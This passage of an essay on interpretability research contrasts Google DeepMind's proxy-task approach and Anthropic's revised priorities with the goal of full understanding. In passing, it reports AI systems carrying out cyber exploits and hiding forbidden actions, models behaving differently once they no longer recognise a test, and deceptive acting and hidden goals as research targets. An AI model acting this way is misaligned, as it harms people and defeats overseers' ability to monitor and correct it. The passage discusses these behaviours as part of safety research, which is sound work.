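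Incentives are part of the difficulty. According to Orgad and colleagues, a new method can be enough to get a paper published, whereas reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Benchmarks such as MIB and AxBench give researchers common tests, but their scores don't show what assumptions a claim depends on.

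### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Its best argument for the change is that researchers can easily fool themselves about their progress. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, but in retrospect it couldn't say what a given improvement in reconstruction meant for its goals. It learned much more from practical tests, such as the comparison with linear probes on harmful requests.

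The team now recommends choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on which success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. It also recommends that researchers try the simplest methods first and develop more complex ones only if those fail. Its main example is Anthropic's attempt to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness. By the team's account, the most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did better than SAE features, even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model.

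The example also shows why practical work needs explanations. Google DeepMind's team points out that the hard part is checking whether a steered model misbehaves because it no longer recognises the test or because of a side effect of the steering. A higher rate of misbehaviour could result from either, so someone has to find out what the vector changed.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift over the following year. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to concentrate on a long-term plan to break models down into readable components and describe how they interact, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this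 way, so people who read only its text may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. The team still does basic research on how models reason and generalise, including descriptions at levels other than individual components.

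A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Orgad and colleagues cite a similar defence of curiosity by the researcher David Bau and accept that exploratory work is necessary. Google DeepMind's team also leaves room for it, but recommends setting a time limit and then looking for a task that can validate the findings. The team itself aims for two weeks, although it says the ideal length will vary. Darwin needed far longer than that, but famous successes are a biased sample, because curious people whose work led nowhere are rarely remembered.

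The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods have overhead that prompting doesn't, so if the field keeps only those that beat prompting, it will select for winning such comparisons rather than for producing understanding. This is a fair worry about benchmarks like AxBench, where prompting did well without explaining anything. It is less convincing against Google DeepMind's proposal, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher might have to discover a goal that someone else has hidden in a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop the model from acting deceptively.

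I think the strongest reason to seek full understanding of a model is to verify that it contains no dangerous mechanisms. An incomplete method can find such a mechanism, but when it finds none, one may still exist in the part of the model it doesn't cover, however many problems the method has found before. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone could credibly claim that a model has no capacity for deception without understanding how it makes decisions. They consider verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms a largely unsolved problem, even for models with public weights.

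Google DeepMind's team doesn't deny this, but doubts that full understanding is within reach. SAEs still reconstruct activations with large errors, self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret, and models designed to be readable remain too expensive at the largest scale. The team calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and would judge it, like any other approach, by its results on tasks.

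Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more optimistically in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. If language models are similar, researchers can study their neurons directly instead of training SAEs to untangle them. The results Shone and Dunlap got from steering and auditing with neurons fit this view.

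Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and it would remove only one of the obstacles. Knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't reveal how thousands of them work together, or which ones would take over if a researcher removed some. Researchers would also need to know these things to guarantee that a model contains no dangerous mechanism.
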